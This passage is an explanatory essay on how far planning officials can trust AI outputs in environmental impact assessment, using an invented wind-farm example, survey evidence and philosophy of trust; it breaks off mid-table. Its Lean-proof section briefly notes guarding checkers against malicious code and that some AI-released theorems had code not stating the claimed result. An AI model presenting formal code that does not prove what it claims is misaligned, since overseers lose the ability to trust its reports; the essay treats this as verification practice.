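# Trust in AI-generated information in decision-making and impact assessment

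## What is an impact assessment, and where does AI enter it?

An impact assessment is a procedure for identifying the likely consequences of a proposed action before deciding on it. The most familiar form, the environmental impact assessment (EIA), covers a single project, such as a motorway or a quarry, and is usually required by law. A strategic environmental assessment (SEA) covers a plan or programme before the individual projects are fixed. Related procedures examine effects on health or on communities.

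Environmental impact assessment (EIA) emerged in the United States in the late 1960s and entered American law through the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). English law adopted it in 1988, following a European directive. According to *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*, an overview by the Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, the process helps officials make an informed decision and lets the public take part, but it does not determine the decision. In principle, an authority may approve a harmful project if it has examined the harm first. Few projects go through the procedure. In the year to March 2023, English local planning authorities received 395,624 applications, and only 332 involved an environmental statement, the English name for the EIA report.

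### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

In the European Union, *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) makes the developer, meaning whoever wants to build, responsible for the report and requires that competent experts prepare it. These experts are mostly private consultants, and the developer usually pays them. An opinion piece in the environmental magazine Ensia argues that this corrupts the work, because consultants who write strict assessments risk being blacklisted by other developers. It also reports that assessments of large dams in Brazilian Amazonia underestimated the area the reservoirs would flood by an average of 65%. AI-assisted reports should therefore be compared with the reports people already write, some of which are bad.

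A public body, which the directive calls the competent authority, then examines the report. This body is the decision-maker, meaning the person or authority that must approve, change or refuse the proposal. It must have, or have access to, enough expertise to examine the report, and it can demand further information from the developer. Before it decides, specialist environmental bodies give their opinions and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the report. The authority must then reach a reasoned conclusion about the project's significant effects and include it in the decision, which people with a sufficient interest can challenge in court.

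The decision-maker therefore relies heavily on a document commissioned by an interested party. Checking it takes staff, and the Office for Environmental Protection lists poor resourcing of planning authorities as a long-standing criticism of the English system.

### The stages, and the AI tools at each

Suppose a company wants to put twelve wind turbines on farmland beside a wetland reserve where geese spend the winter. The AI tools in this invented example are real, though many are still pilots.

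The procedure begins with screening, in which the authority decides whether the project needs an EIA. European Union law does not require one for every wind farm. National authorities examine each case or apply thresholds, considering factors such as size and location, and an adjacent bird reserve would weigh heavily. *Natural language processing in impact assessment* (Hung, Kumar and Fischer, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model searches a project description for activities that trigger a screening criterion. *PermitAI*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes a similar aid that the laboratory is developing as part of a larger set of tools. The aid helps experts find categorical exclusions, the classes of action that NEPA exempts from detailed review.

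Scoping comes next and determines what the report must cover. For the wind farm, that means geese, noise and landscape, and probably very little about sewage. *Modernising Environmental Impact Assessment through AI in Hong Kong* (Clara U, 2026) presents a chatbot from Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department that identifies key issues from basic project information and a site boundary. It draws on a library of more than 300 study briefs and 260 EIA reports. Many tools in this field use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a chosen library and a language model then writes an answer from the passages it finds.

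Then ecologists establish the baseline, the state of the environment before the project begins. On the invented site, they would count geese for at least one winter. AI use is probably most advanced at this stage. The Star's *Hong Kong strengthens environmental impact reviews with AI, laser-armed robot dogs* (2026) describes three rotating cameras at the Hong Kong Wetland Park, each covering a radius of up to 500 metres. Software identifies birds from images and from calls, which help with nocturnal and well-hidden species. In The Irish Times' *Ecologists are leaving the field as AI moves in* (2026), Andrew Speer of the ecological consultancy Scott Cawley describes a bat survey that produced 47 hours of footage. AI extracted the relevant clips, but Speer's team still audited the results by hand because an ecologist may have to defend every data point in a planning application or a court case.

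After establishing the baseline, the consultants predict how many geese will hit the turbine blades and how many will abandon the fields. There are fewer examples of AI at this stage. IAIA's *Session Chair Reports* (2025), from the annual conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment, mention a World Bank model that forecasts violence in the Democratic Republic of Congo so that staff can adapt a project there. In the same collection, the chair of a session on biodiversity advised caution with AI, especially for modelling.

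Someone must also judge whether a predicted effect is significant. Forty dead geese a year might be trivial for one population and ruinous for another, and even when people agree on the biology, they will disagree about how much loss a given amount of electricity justifies. U leaves ethical judgement, and the balancing of development against environment, to humans. Hung and colleagues list six categories of language tool, none of which is for judging significance. But a chatbot's list of "key issues" at scoping already reflects a rough judgement of what matters. Two session chairs at the IAIA conference warned that environmental trade-offs often rest on value judgements, and that AI can hide them.

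Mitigation means reducing the harm in a fixed order of preference: avoiding it, then minimising it, then repairing it, and only then compensating for it elsewhere. The wind company might move four turbines out of the flight path before it offers to buy another field for the geese. In U, planners used a shared environmental database to redraw a transport route, which shortened its tunnel sections through wetlands from 5 kilometres to 0.8 kilometres. The platform combines AI with ordinary digital mapping, and it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

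The findings of an impact assessment go into a report. NAEP's *Cutting Edge Technologies Transforming Environmental Practice* (2026), a presentation to American environmental professionals, lists drafting first among current uses of AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing software that gathers project data and helps experts draft, citing each source so that they can verify it.

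During consultation the farmers, the birdwatchers and the reserve's managers send in comments, perhaps thousands of them. The laboratory's CommentNEPA tool finds the separate concerns in each letter and sorts them. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reports that by August 2025 staff at several federal agencies were testing the tool, and that they could see which comments it had drawn on and correct the result. On the objectors' side, Hung and colleagues have seen campaign groups use AI text generators to write letters objecting to planning applications.

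The authority then reviews the report. The Hong Kong chatbot compares sections of a report with the official technical requirements and flags whatever is missing or inconsistent. In England, the Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* notes that local planning authorities are increasingly exploring AI for managing and deciding cases. An authority that has used it must tell the Inspectorate. A reviewer who suspects that a consultant used AI has only professional knowledge to go on because, as Hung and colleagues point out, there is no known way to work back from a finished text to the instructions and data behind it.

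If the authority approves the wind farm, monitoring shows whether the geese come back. The same bird-recognition cameras can be used for this. When the Office for Environmental Protection surveyed practitioners, better feedback on actual impacts, which monitoring provides, topped the list of changes needed. Without records of what past projects did, nobody can test an AI model's predictions against outcomes.

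The main attraction of these tools is speed. In *LCQ5*, a written reply to Hong Kong's legislature in April 2026, the environment secretary credits the shared database with cutting EIA work from about 36–48 months to 15–24. The government also simplified its assessment rules in 2023, so the software is unlikely to account for the whole reduction. The U.S. Department of Energy cites efficiency gains of up to 50% from the American tools, which it funds.

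### Four kinds of AI output

An AI output is any text, classification, prediction or recommendation that an AI system produces. Four invented sentences from the wind farm's report show why no single method of checking works for all AI outputs.

- "A 2019 study found that geese do not feed within 400 metres of turbines." This is a retrieved fact with a citation. To check it, a reader finds the study and sees whether it supports the sentence. The characteristic failure is hallucination, false content that an AI presents as fact, such as a study that does not exist.
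- "The cameras recorded 1,140 flights by white-fronted geese." This is a classification: software has put each image into a category. An ecologist checks it by labelling a sample of the images by hand and comparing.
- "The turbines will kill between 20 and 60 geese a year." This is a prediction, and nobody can look up the answer before the decision. The authority can ask how the same method performed on wind farms that already exist, and how far the result moves when the assumptions change.
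- "This loss is not significant." This is a judgement of significance. Evidence bears on it, but no measurement settles it. What a reviewer can examine is the reasons, the threshold, and whether the person who set the threshold had the authority to do so.

A single accuracy figure for classifications can be misleading when one category is rare. If 20 of 10,000 bird images show a rare protected species, software that is right 99% of the time about both the rare birds and the common ones will find all or nearly all of the 20. But it will also mislabel about 100 common birds as rare, so roughly five out of six reported sightings of the rare species will be false. The hand-checked sample therefore has to include many of the images that the software flagged as rare, and some that it did not.

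The four kinds also build on one another. The judgement depends on the predicted deaths, and the prediction depends on the flight count and the cited study. If the study does not exist, the judgement loses part of its support, even though its wording looks sound. A language model can produce all four sentences in one smooth paragraph with the same confident tone.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and legitimacy

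The software that counts geese for the planning officer is trustworthy if it has the qualities that make it right to rely on it for this purpose, such as good results on geese in poor winter light. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the officer believes the software to be, rightly or wrongly. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the software without checking everything it produces. Reliance is the act of using the count, which the officer may do without any trust, for example to meet a deadline. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong count, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Legitimacy belongs to the procedure as a whole, and can mean either that people ought to accept its results or that they do accept them. A procedure can be legitimate in the first sense but not the second, for example when villagers reject an accurate and well-checked count simply because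 a machine made it.

### How much do practitioners use AI?

Lists of tools give little idea of how AI is used in ordinary work. The closest thing to a census of that use is a survey of 20 people, conducted from 6 August to 22 September 2025 and reported in *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment* (Bond and Dusík, 2025). Four respondents had helped to write the profession's principles on AI, seven came from the IAIA conference, where the survey targeted people presenting real applications of AI, eight belonged to a working group on digital tools at development banks and United Nations agencies, and one was anonymous.

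AI use was most advanced in screening, and there were signs of early use in synthesising an assessment's conclusions. Only one person reported that AI was "always applied" at any stage, and that person's consultancy specialises in AI for this field. All but one of the "often applied" answers came from the development-bank group.

The respondents expected practitioners to move from being "originators" of text to being "checkers", at least for simple and repetitive passages, while people would still lead the complex analysis. Some thought this would give junior staff fewer chances to learn the work they were supposed to check. The respondents hoped AI would make authorities' reviews faster and more consistent, and partly ease staff shortages. They also feared that officials would rely too heavily on AI outputs, and some worried that, in an extreme case, authorities would hand review entirely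 to AI and undermine democratic legitimacy.

Bond and Dusík surveyed 20 people, chosen because they already worked with AI or thought about it, which probably makes AI use look more common than it is. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. The respondents they classify are consultants, academics and staff of international institutions, so the hopes and fears about planning authorities come largely from outside those authorities. The survey is good evidence that certain uses exist and that informed people hold certain worries, but it cannot show what share of assessments contain AI output.

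In a Danish study, *From AI potentials to everyday practice*, Filipsen, Lyhne and Ravn Boess (2025) interviewed 19 consultants, officials and developers. The interviewees were strongly motivated to explore AI for streamlining repetitive tasks, making reports more consistent and sharing knowledge. The obstacles were limited expertise, a lack of guidelines, doubts about the reliability of data, and organisational constraints. Interviews like these are better for explaining why people hold back than for measuring how many do, but *From Motivation to Implementation* (Filipsen, 2025), a master's thesis on the same subject, describes actual use as still limited.

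Later surveys cover neighbouring fields. *The Governance Gap in AI Adoption for Environmental Due Diligence* (Crocker and Agadoni, 2026) reports on American professionals who investigate the environmental condition of property for clients. About 47% used general-purpose AI tools at work, while 51% of firms had no specific guidance on AI use and more than three-quarters of respondents had received no training. Crocker and Agadoni work for LightBox, the data company that ran the survey, and they do not report the number of respondents. In Australia, SIMNA's *AI use in social impact measurement* reports that AI use is widespread among people who measure social impact, but that most of them feel only somewhat confident with it. Neither survey covers statutory EIA, but together they make it unlikely that AI use is still confined to specialists in 2026.

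AI can also enter after the report is written. In the LightBox survey, one consultant described a party who put a completed site report through ChatGPT and concluded that there were "no problems", although the report clearly documented environmental conditions at the site.

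## Must a decision-maker trust an AI before using what it says?

Sibout Nooteboom (2025) argues that trust has to come first in *Making SEA stronger with Artificial Intelligence*, a draft essay for the IAIA conference in Bologna. He works at the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA) and writes as an assessment practitioner, "not being an AI expert". According to NCEA's *EA and strategic capacity*, the essay belongs with a later journal article with a warning in its title that AI could both support and undermine trust in impact assessment.

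1. Decision-makers can use AI-generated information in an assessment if they consider it relevant to a choice they want to make.
2. To consider it relevant, they must first assume that it is trustworthy.
3. So AI-generated information enters an assessment only if decision-makers assume that it is trustworthy.
4. Some AI experts doubt that people will always be able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy.
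5. An AI that is untrustworthy, or that people merely consider untrustworthy, could therefore make assessments less effective.

Nooteboom leaves step 3 unstated, and it does not quite follow, because step 1 uses "if" where the conclusion requires "only if". For example, a rule that ticket-holders may enter does not bar everyone else. The charitable reading is that Nooteboom meant "only if".

Step 2 is about perceived trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers call this simply "trustworthiness". Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only which outputs officials will use, not which ones they should use.

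### Using an output without trusting it

Step 1, read as "only if", does not fit the ordinary procedure. The consultants may put an AI-written sentence about geese into the wind farm's report before any official has seen it. Missing information can also influence a decision. If software summarises 3,000 letters from the public and leaves out the one that mentions a roost, the omission affects the outcome even though nobody judged that letter irrelevant.

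Step 2 is weaker still, because people can usually see that a statement is relevant before they know whether it is true. Suppose a chatbot's output includes the claim that geese roost at night in the northern field. If they do, four turbines have to move. A planning officer with no confidence in the chatbot can still see that the claim matters and ask an ecologist to visit the field with a thermal camera. If the ecologist finds 300 geese, the chatbot's output was the lead, but the evidence in the file is the ecologist's count.

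Following a lead does take a little trust, as Nooteboom could reply, since nobody would send an ecologist to check randomly generated sentences. But the officer only has to think the claim is likely enough to be right to justify a night's fieldwork. A one-in-five chance might be enough, though few people would call a source with that record trustworthy.

People also rely on tools they do not much trust. The Australian survey of social impact measurement found widespread AI use among people who mostly felt only somewhat confident with it. The respondents were practitioners, not the officials who approve projects, so this is indirect evidence about decision-makers. However, NCEA's *Letter to IAPA editor* (2020) describes people's trust in an assessment's results as correlated with their willingness to act on them. That is plausible, and it supports the claim that trust makes use more likely,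 which is weaker than Nooteboom's claim.

The argument is stronger when nobody will check the AI's work. Nooteboom imagines an AI carrying out whole assessments by itself, provided that the responsible authority trusts it to do so adequately. An authority that handed over the entire job would have no findings of its own to rely on. Haste or lack of staff might still lead it to hand over the job without trusting the AI, but it could not do so responsibly without good reason to expect adequate work. Nooteboom makes a similar claim about parties looking for answers together, who will use an AI "only if they all trust that AI".

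### Relying on the person who signs

An officer who cannot check a goose forecast may rely on the ecologist who signed it. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance, arguing that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you could not understand the expert's evidence. One example was a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how the team arrived at its central number. No single person had all the evidence, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody knew the result. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig stressed that such knowledge depends on the expert's honesty as well as competence.

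On this account, the officer can accept an AI-assisted forecast without having any attitude to the AI, because the officer trusts the ecologist, who has tested the software. But how well this works depends on the ecologist's reasons for relying on the software. One ecologist may have compared the software's counts with a sample of images, while another pasted the number in without checking it, and the two reports can look identical. In the second case, the officer believes that the forecast rests on professional judgement when it rests on the software alone.

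Sometimes even a conscientious signatory cannot follow how the software reached its result. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Each of Hardwig's physicists could, at least in principle, find a colleague able to answer for any part of the work, but with an opaque system there may be a part that no colleague can answer for.

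A signature is still useful because it identifies a person whom the authority can question and, if necessary, hold responsible, which gives that person a motive to check what they sign. The motive is weaker when the developer is paying them and would prefer a low estimate of goose deaths.

### Is "trust" even the right word?

Annette Baier drew the classic distinction between trust and mere reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). To trust people, on Baier's account, is to be vulnerable to their ill will while counting on them not to show it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they
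had relied on his habits without trusting him to tell them the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a related standard answer, that trust involves optimism that others will take care of what we have entrusted to them.

Several philosophers conclude that AI may be reliable but cannot be trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, set out the objection as a dilemma. If trust means expecting goodwill, or expecting someone to honour an obligation, then software cannot be trusted, because it has no goodwill and cannot bear an obligation. If trust means predicting how something will probably behave, then software can be trusted, but so can a bus timetable, and critics say that this is only reliance. Mark Ryan therefore proposes replacing the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson also worries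 that if people treat an AI as a responsible party, the company that made it can blame the AI when something goes wrong.

Defenders of trust in AI have several replies, and the best of them concede a good deal to the critics. Philip Nickel considers a physician who lets a system answer a medical question she would otherwise have to answer herself. She can reasonably expect the system to work as it should, but its designers are the ones obliged to make it work. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi object that designers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do, which makes it harder to say what one is trusting them to do. Georg Starke and colleagues go further and attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, comparing them to a door key designed so that its owner cannot remove it without locking the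 door. I doubt many planning officers would hold a system responsible on the basis of such minimal agency.

For an officer reviewing a report, much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. The definition given earlier doesn't require goodwill, so a good thermometer is trustworthy. Bryson's point about responsibility still holds under this definition, and accuracy is still not always enough. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on that basis would be acting wrongly, however accurate the network was. Similarly, even if software might predict very accurately which villages lack the money to go to court, that would be a bad reason to put turbines next to them.

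Onora O'Neill's work suggests that use comes before trust, the reverse of Nooteboom's order. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, and often since, O'Neill has argued that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. That means looking for evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task, and withholding trust where the evidence is poor. For goose-counting software, the evidence comes from running it on images that ecologists have already labelled, so somebody has to use the outputs, under supervision, before anyone has grounds to trust them.

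Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* treats trust in objects as ordinary. A climber trusts a rope by putting worries about it out of mind, and a person trusts an online calendar by simply going where it indicates. A reviewer of an AI-assisted report should withhold this kind of trust, since reviewing consists of asking questions. But nobody can question everything. The officer who compares the software's count with an ecologist's count has probably stopped asking whether the ecologist's binoculars work. Any check relies on some unquestioned trust, so the practical issue is which things deserve it.

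### Believing a result that nobody can follow

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose that a computer simulation deserves trust if the process behind it is reliable, even if that process is opaque. Durán has since extended this view to algorithms more broadly. A simulation takes too many steps for a human to inspect them all, so if inspecting every step were the only way to justify a belief, nobody would be justified in believing its results.

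Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, which isn't true of a good cup that an unreliable machine made by luck. You can benefit from the machine's reliability without knowing how it works, but you need some reason to think it reliable.

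Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons, illustrated below with a model that predicts how many geese will hit the turbines.

- Verification and validation: programmers test whether the code solves the model's equations correctly, and ecologists compare its predictions with carcasses found at existing wind farms.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree.
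- A history of successes and failures: the authority looks at how the same methods did on earlier projects.
- Expert knowledge: people who know geese say whether the result is believable.

These differ in strength, and Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge alone rather weak because experts can be idiosyncratic. They also require reasons to think that the tests are reliable, so a comparison with carcass counts is worth little if foxes removed half the carcasses. They leave open where this chain of reasons ends.

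Computational reliabilism answers the objection that one may never believe a black box, but it does not settle when to act on its output. Durán and Pozzi describe a reliable algorithm as one that gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". Taken literally, this would include an algorithm that does so 51% of the time. They give the example of a generally reliable medical AI that tells a patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable after that error, but its general reliability does not help that patient. They also warn that when only a few indicators of reliability are available, those few can have too much influence. An authority that has only one impressive accuracy figure is in this position.

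### How likely to be right is likely enough?

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

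Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. In impact assessment, the consultant would supply the probability and the authority would supply the values. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why this division is hard to maintain. In research on the chemical dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide has to lean towards false alarms or towards missed tumours, before there is a probability to report. Bird-recognition software involves the same kind of choice, because someone set the confidence threshold for labelling a blurred image as a rare goose. The officer reading the totals may never learn who set it or why.

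A small calculation shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose the AI output is that no geese roost in the northern field. Ignoring the output means paying for the usual winter survey, and we can set the value of that course at zero. Using a right output brings a gain B, because the developer saves the survey. Using a wrong one brings a loss L, because turbines go up beside a roost. If p is the probability that the output is right, the expected value of using it without checking is

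pB − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero, and so better than ignoring the output, only if

p > L/(B + L).

With B = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. If the field may hold the last roost on that coast, L might be 990, which raises the threshold to 990/1,000, or 0.99. An output with a 95% chance of being right meets the first threshold but not the second, even though the software is the same.

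The officer could also run a perfect check first, such as a few nights with a thermal camera, at cost c. The officer then uses the output if it passes and goes back to the full survey if it fails, so the expected value is pB − c. Checking is better than using the output unchecked if c is below (1 − p)L, the expected loss that the check prevents. It is better than ignoring the output if c is below pB. The second condition matters when p is under the threshold, because ignoring the output is then better than using it unchecked.

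| What the output says | B | L | Threshold for p | Value of unchecked use at p = 0.95 | Most a perfect check is worth at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roost, ordinary field | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 |
| No roost, possibly the last on the coast | 10 | 990 | 0.99 | −40 | 9.5 |
| Rare geese present | 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 85 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a warning instead of an all-clear, and the stakes are reversed. Acting on the warning wastes a little money if it is false and saves a colony if it is true, so the threshold falls to 0.10. In the earlier example of the bird cameras, only about one in six reported sightings of the rare species (about 0.17) was genuine, which would be enough to act on here. An authority could reasonably accept an AI's warnings while refusing its all-clears.

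The checking formula also shows what is wrong with step 2 of Nooteboom's argument. Suppose that an output in the ordinary field, where B = 10, has only a 30% chance of being right. Using it unchecked has an expected value of 3 − 63, or −60, but a perfect check is worth making at any cost below 3. So the officer has good reason to use the output as a lead while believing that it is probably false.

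Estimating p is harder than doing the arithmetic, because p applies to this particular output at this site, and an average accuracy figure from elsewhere may be a poor guide to it. Showing that a system meets a high threshold also takes a lot of evidence. If it makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it is right more than 90% of the time therefore takes about 30 tests without an error, and showing 99% takes about 300. That is feasible for photographs of birds, but I would be surprised if any authority had good monitoring records from 300 comparable wind farms beside goose reserves, let alone 300 correct predictions.

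B and L are harder still, because they usually fall on different people. The developer saves the cost of the survey, while the geese and birdwatchers bear the loss. A developer who counts only the fine for damaging a roost will set a lower threshold than the reserve's manager, even if they agree on p. Putting a number on the last roost on the coast is a value judgement, and the public authority has to answer for it.

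### A proof and a goose forecast

Some outputs can be checked perfectly and with little effort. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

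They had four grounds. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the library's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered. The result would have held even if the proof had come from someone trying to cheat.

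*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. This conflict of interest would be alarming in most fields, but it hardly matters here because anyone who doubts the result can run the checkers again without Claude.

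Some trust is still needed, but in much smaller things. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean depends on a small component, the kernel, which has to approve every proof. Because the kernel could contain a bug, Lean's developers recommend using several checkers, hoping they won't all have the same bug. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

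A person must also make sure the computer has checked the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result of the paper.

An output can be opaque to humans and still be safe to use, if something simpler than its producer can check it. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, which complicates a contrast that philosophers often draw. Durán, for example, notes that mathematicians can survey a proof step by step, whereas nobody can do this with the computations behind an algorithm's output. When every machine check of the Riemann proof had succeeded, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was still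 working on a version for human readers, and the 265-page draft of 22 November rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not itself prove outright. People therefore had excellent grounds to believe the theorem before they had a full explanation of it.

A goose forecast has no such checker. Suppose a model predicts that 2,000 geese a year would hit the turbines if they took no action to avoid them, and assumes that 98% will steer clear. That gives 40 deaths a year, but the figure would be 20 if 99% steered clear and 60 if 97% did. Software can check the arithmetic with certainty, however complicated it is, but it can't confirm how many geese at this reserve will avoid these turbines. The decision has to be made before anyone can observe that.

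Waiting may not show whether the forecast was right. If the authority refuses permission, there will be no turbines to test it against. If the authority approves the project and ecologists later estimate 70 deaths, the model may have been wrong, the year may have been unusual, or the estimate may have overcorrected for carcasses taken by foxes. The officer can and should check the cited studies, the flight counts and the code beforehand. But for the avoidance rate, the officer has to rely on how geese behaved at other wind farms and on someone's judgement that this site is similar enough.

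## How do people decide whether an AI is trustworthy?

Suppose the wind farm's report has a chapter on noise, which a language model drafted from the consultants' data and an acoustician signed. The chapter predicts 38 decibels at the nearest farmhouse, where the limit is 40. The planning officer cannot see directly how well the model does this kind of work, and has to judge that from the prose, the tables, the consultancy's logo and perhaps a line about testing.

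### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much research on such beliefs starts from a theory of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to other people because you expect them to do something that matters to you, even if you cannot monitor them. In this model, people judge someone's trustworthiness mainly by three qualities.

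- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it, as a mentor may want to help a protégé.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost fails this test, unless the other person accepts that principle.

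These qualities can come apart. The acoustician may be able and honest, and still feel no particular concern for the family in the farmhouse.

Ability applies easily to a machine, but benevolence and integrity fit poorly, as the philosophers' objection about goodwill would suggest. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties who seem to act "with volition". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the scheme to cover performance (how well the automation works), process (whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose takes the place of benevolence, but it concerns the people behind the machine. The officer might ask whether the vendor built the software to predict noise or to help developers get permission.

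People may see goodwill in the AI itself. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three, and with or without a short rationale. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem more versatile but had no other reliable effect. Among participants who thought it equally intelligent, those who found it more humanlike tended to rate it as more benevolent, though not reliably as more able or honest. The researchers measured these impressions at the same time, so the study cannot show which caused which.

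### Calibrated trust

Lee and See also popularised the idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. People overtrust automation when they trust it more than its capabilities justify, and distrust it when they trust it less. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

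A single level of trust can also be too crude. If the noise software is excellent on flat ground but poor in a valley, an officer who considers it "fairly good" overall will trust it too little for the farmhouse on the plain and too much for the one in the valley. Lee and See call the ability to make such distinctions specificity.

However, if a model is 85% accurate, it is unclear how much willingness to depend on it would match that accuracy. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, therefore compare two things of the same kind: how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy a person thinks it is. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how people get from the first to the second.

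### From cues to a belief

In the model, actual trustworthiness is the degree to which a system meets a person's standards for a particular task. A novice who does worse alone may reasonably accept a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate, while an expert may require 95%, so the same system can be trustworthy for one and not the other. The law and the authority's policies set some of a planning officer's standards, and the family in the farmhouse may have stricter standards than the officer.

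People cannot observe an AI's actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. Schlicker and colleagues draw on psychological theories of how people judge personality, in which an observer might infer that someone is extraverted because they are talkative and wear colourful clothes. With an AI, the cues might be an accuracy figure, an explanation, a logo or the look of the interface. The resulting belief is the system's perceived trustworthiness. It is accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and the person detects them and uses them well.

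Suppose the noise software included only six of the twelve turbines, and all twelve are equally loud and equally far from the farmhouse. Doubling the number of equal sources adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels. The correct prediction is therefore 41 decibels, which is over the limit.

The most relevant cue is the table of turbine positions that the software used, because it has six rows when there should be twelve, one for each turbine. The quality of the prose is almost irrelevant. The table is available only if the consultants put it in the report. If it is in Appendix F, an officer with a deadline may never open it, and so fail to detect the cue. An officer who opens it still has to realise that each row is a turbine and that six are missing.

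People often give cues the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale test results did, and early errors counted more than later ones. An officer who got a silly answer to their first chatbot question might therefore be too suspicious of a reliable AI-generated chapter on noise. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support a claim only weakly. Readers benefit more from citations if they open them.

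A rough calculation shows why publishing more information may not be enough. Suppose consultants include the turbine table in 80% of reports, officers open it in half of those, and they interpret it correctly three times out of four. Officers will then catch the error in 30% of the reports that contain it (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). Including the table in every report would raise this only to 37.5%, whereas getting officers to open every table already published would raise it to 60%.

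Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. If the consultants left out the table and everything else in the chapter looked right, an officer who weighed the available cues sensibly would have a justified but false belief. More training would not help the officer, but a requirement to publish the inputs might.

The model is a conceptual proposal, and Schlicker and colleagues do not specify how people combine cues. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) applies the model to a university's chatbot and ChatGPT but does not test its mechanisms experimentally. For now, the model is most useful as a list of places where a judgement can go wrong.

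### Which cues do people use?

In 2019, before chatbots were in common use, *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz) tested seven possible influences on trust. Each of the 320 online participants read two short descriptions, one of an AI involved in planning meals and one of an AI involved in setting a prison sentence. The other details varied at random. Participants rated each process on four-point scales, and the table shows the average ratings for trustworthiness. Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with one factor after accounting for the others.

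| What varied | Average ratings | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
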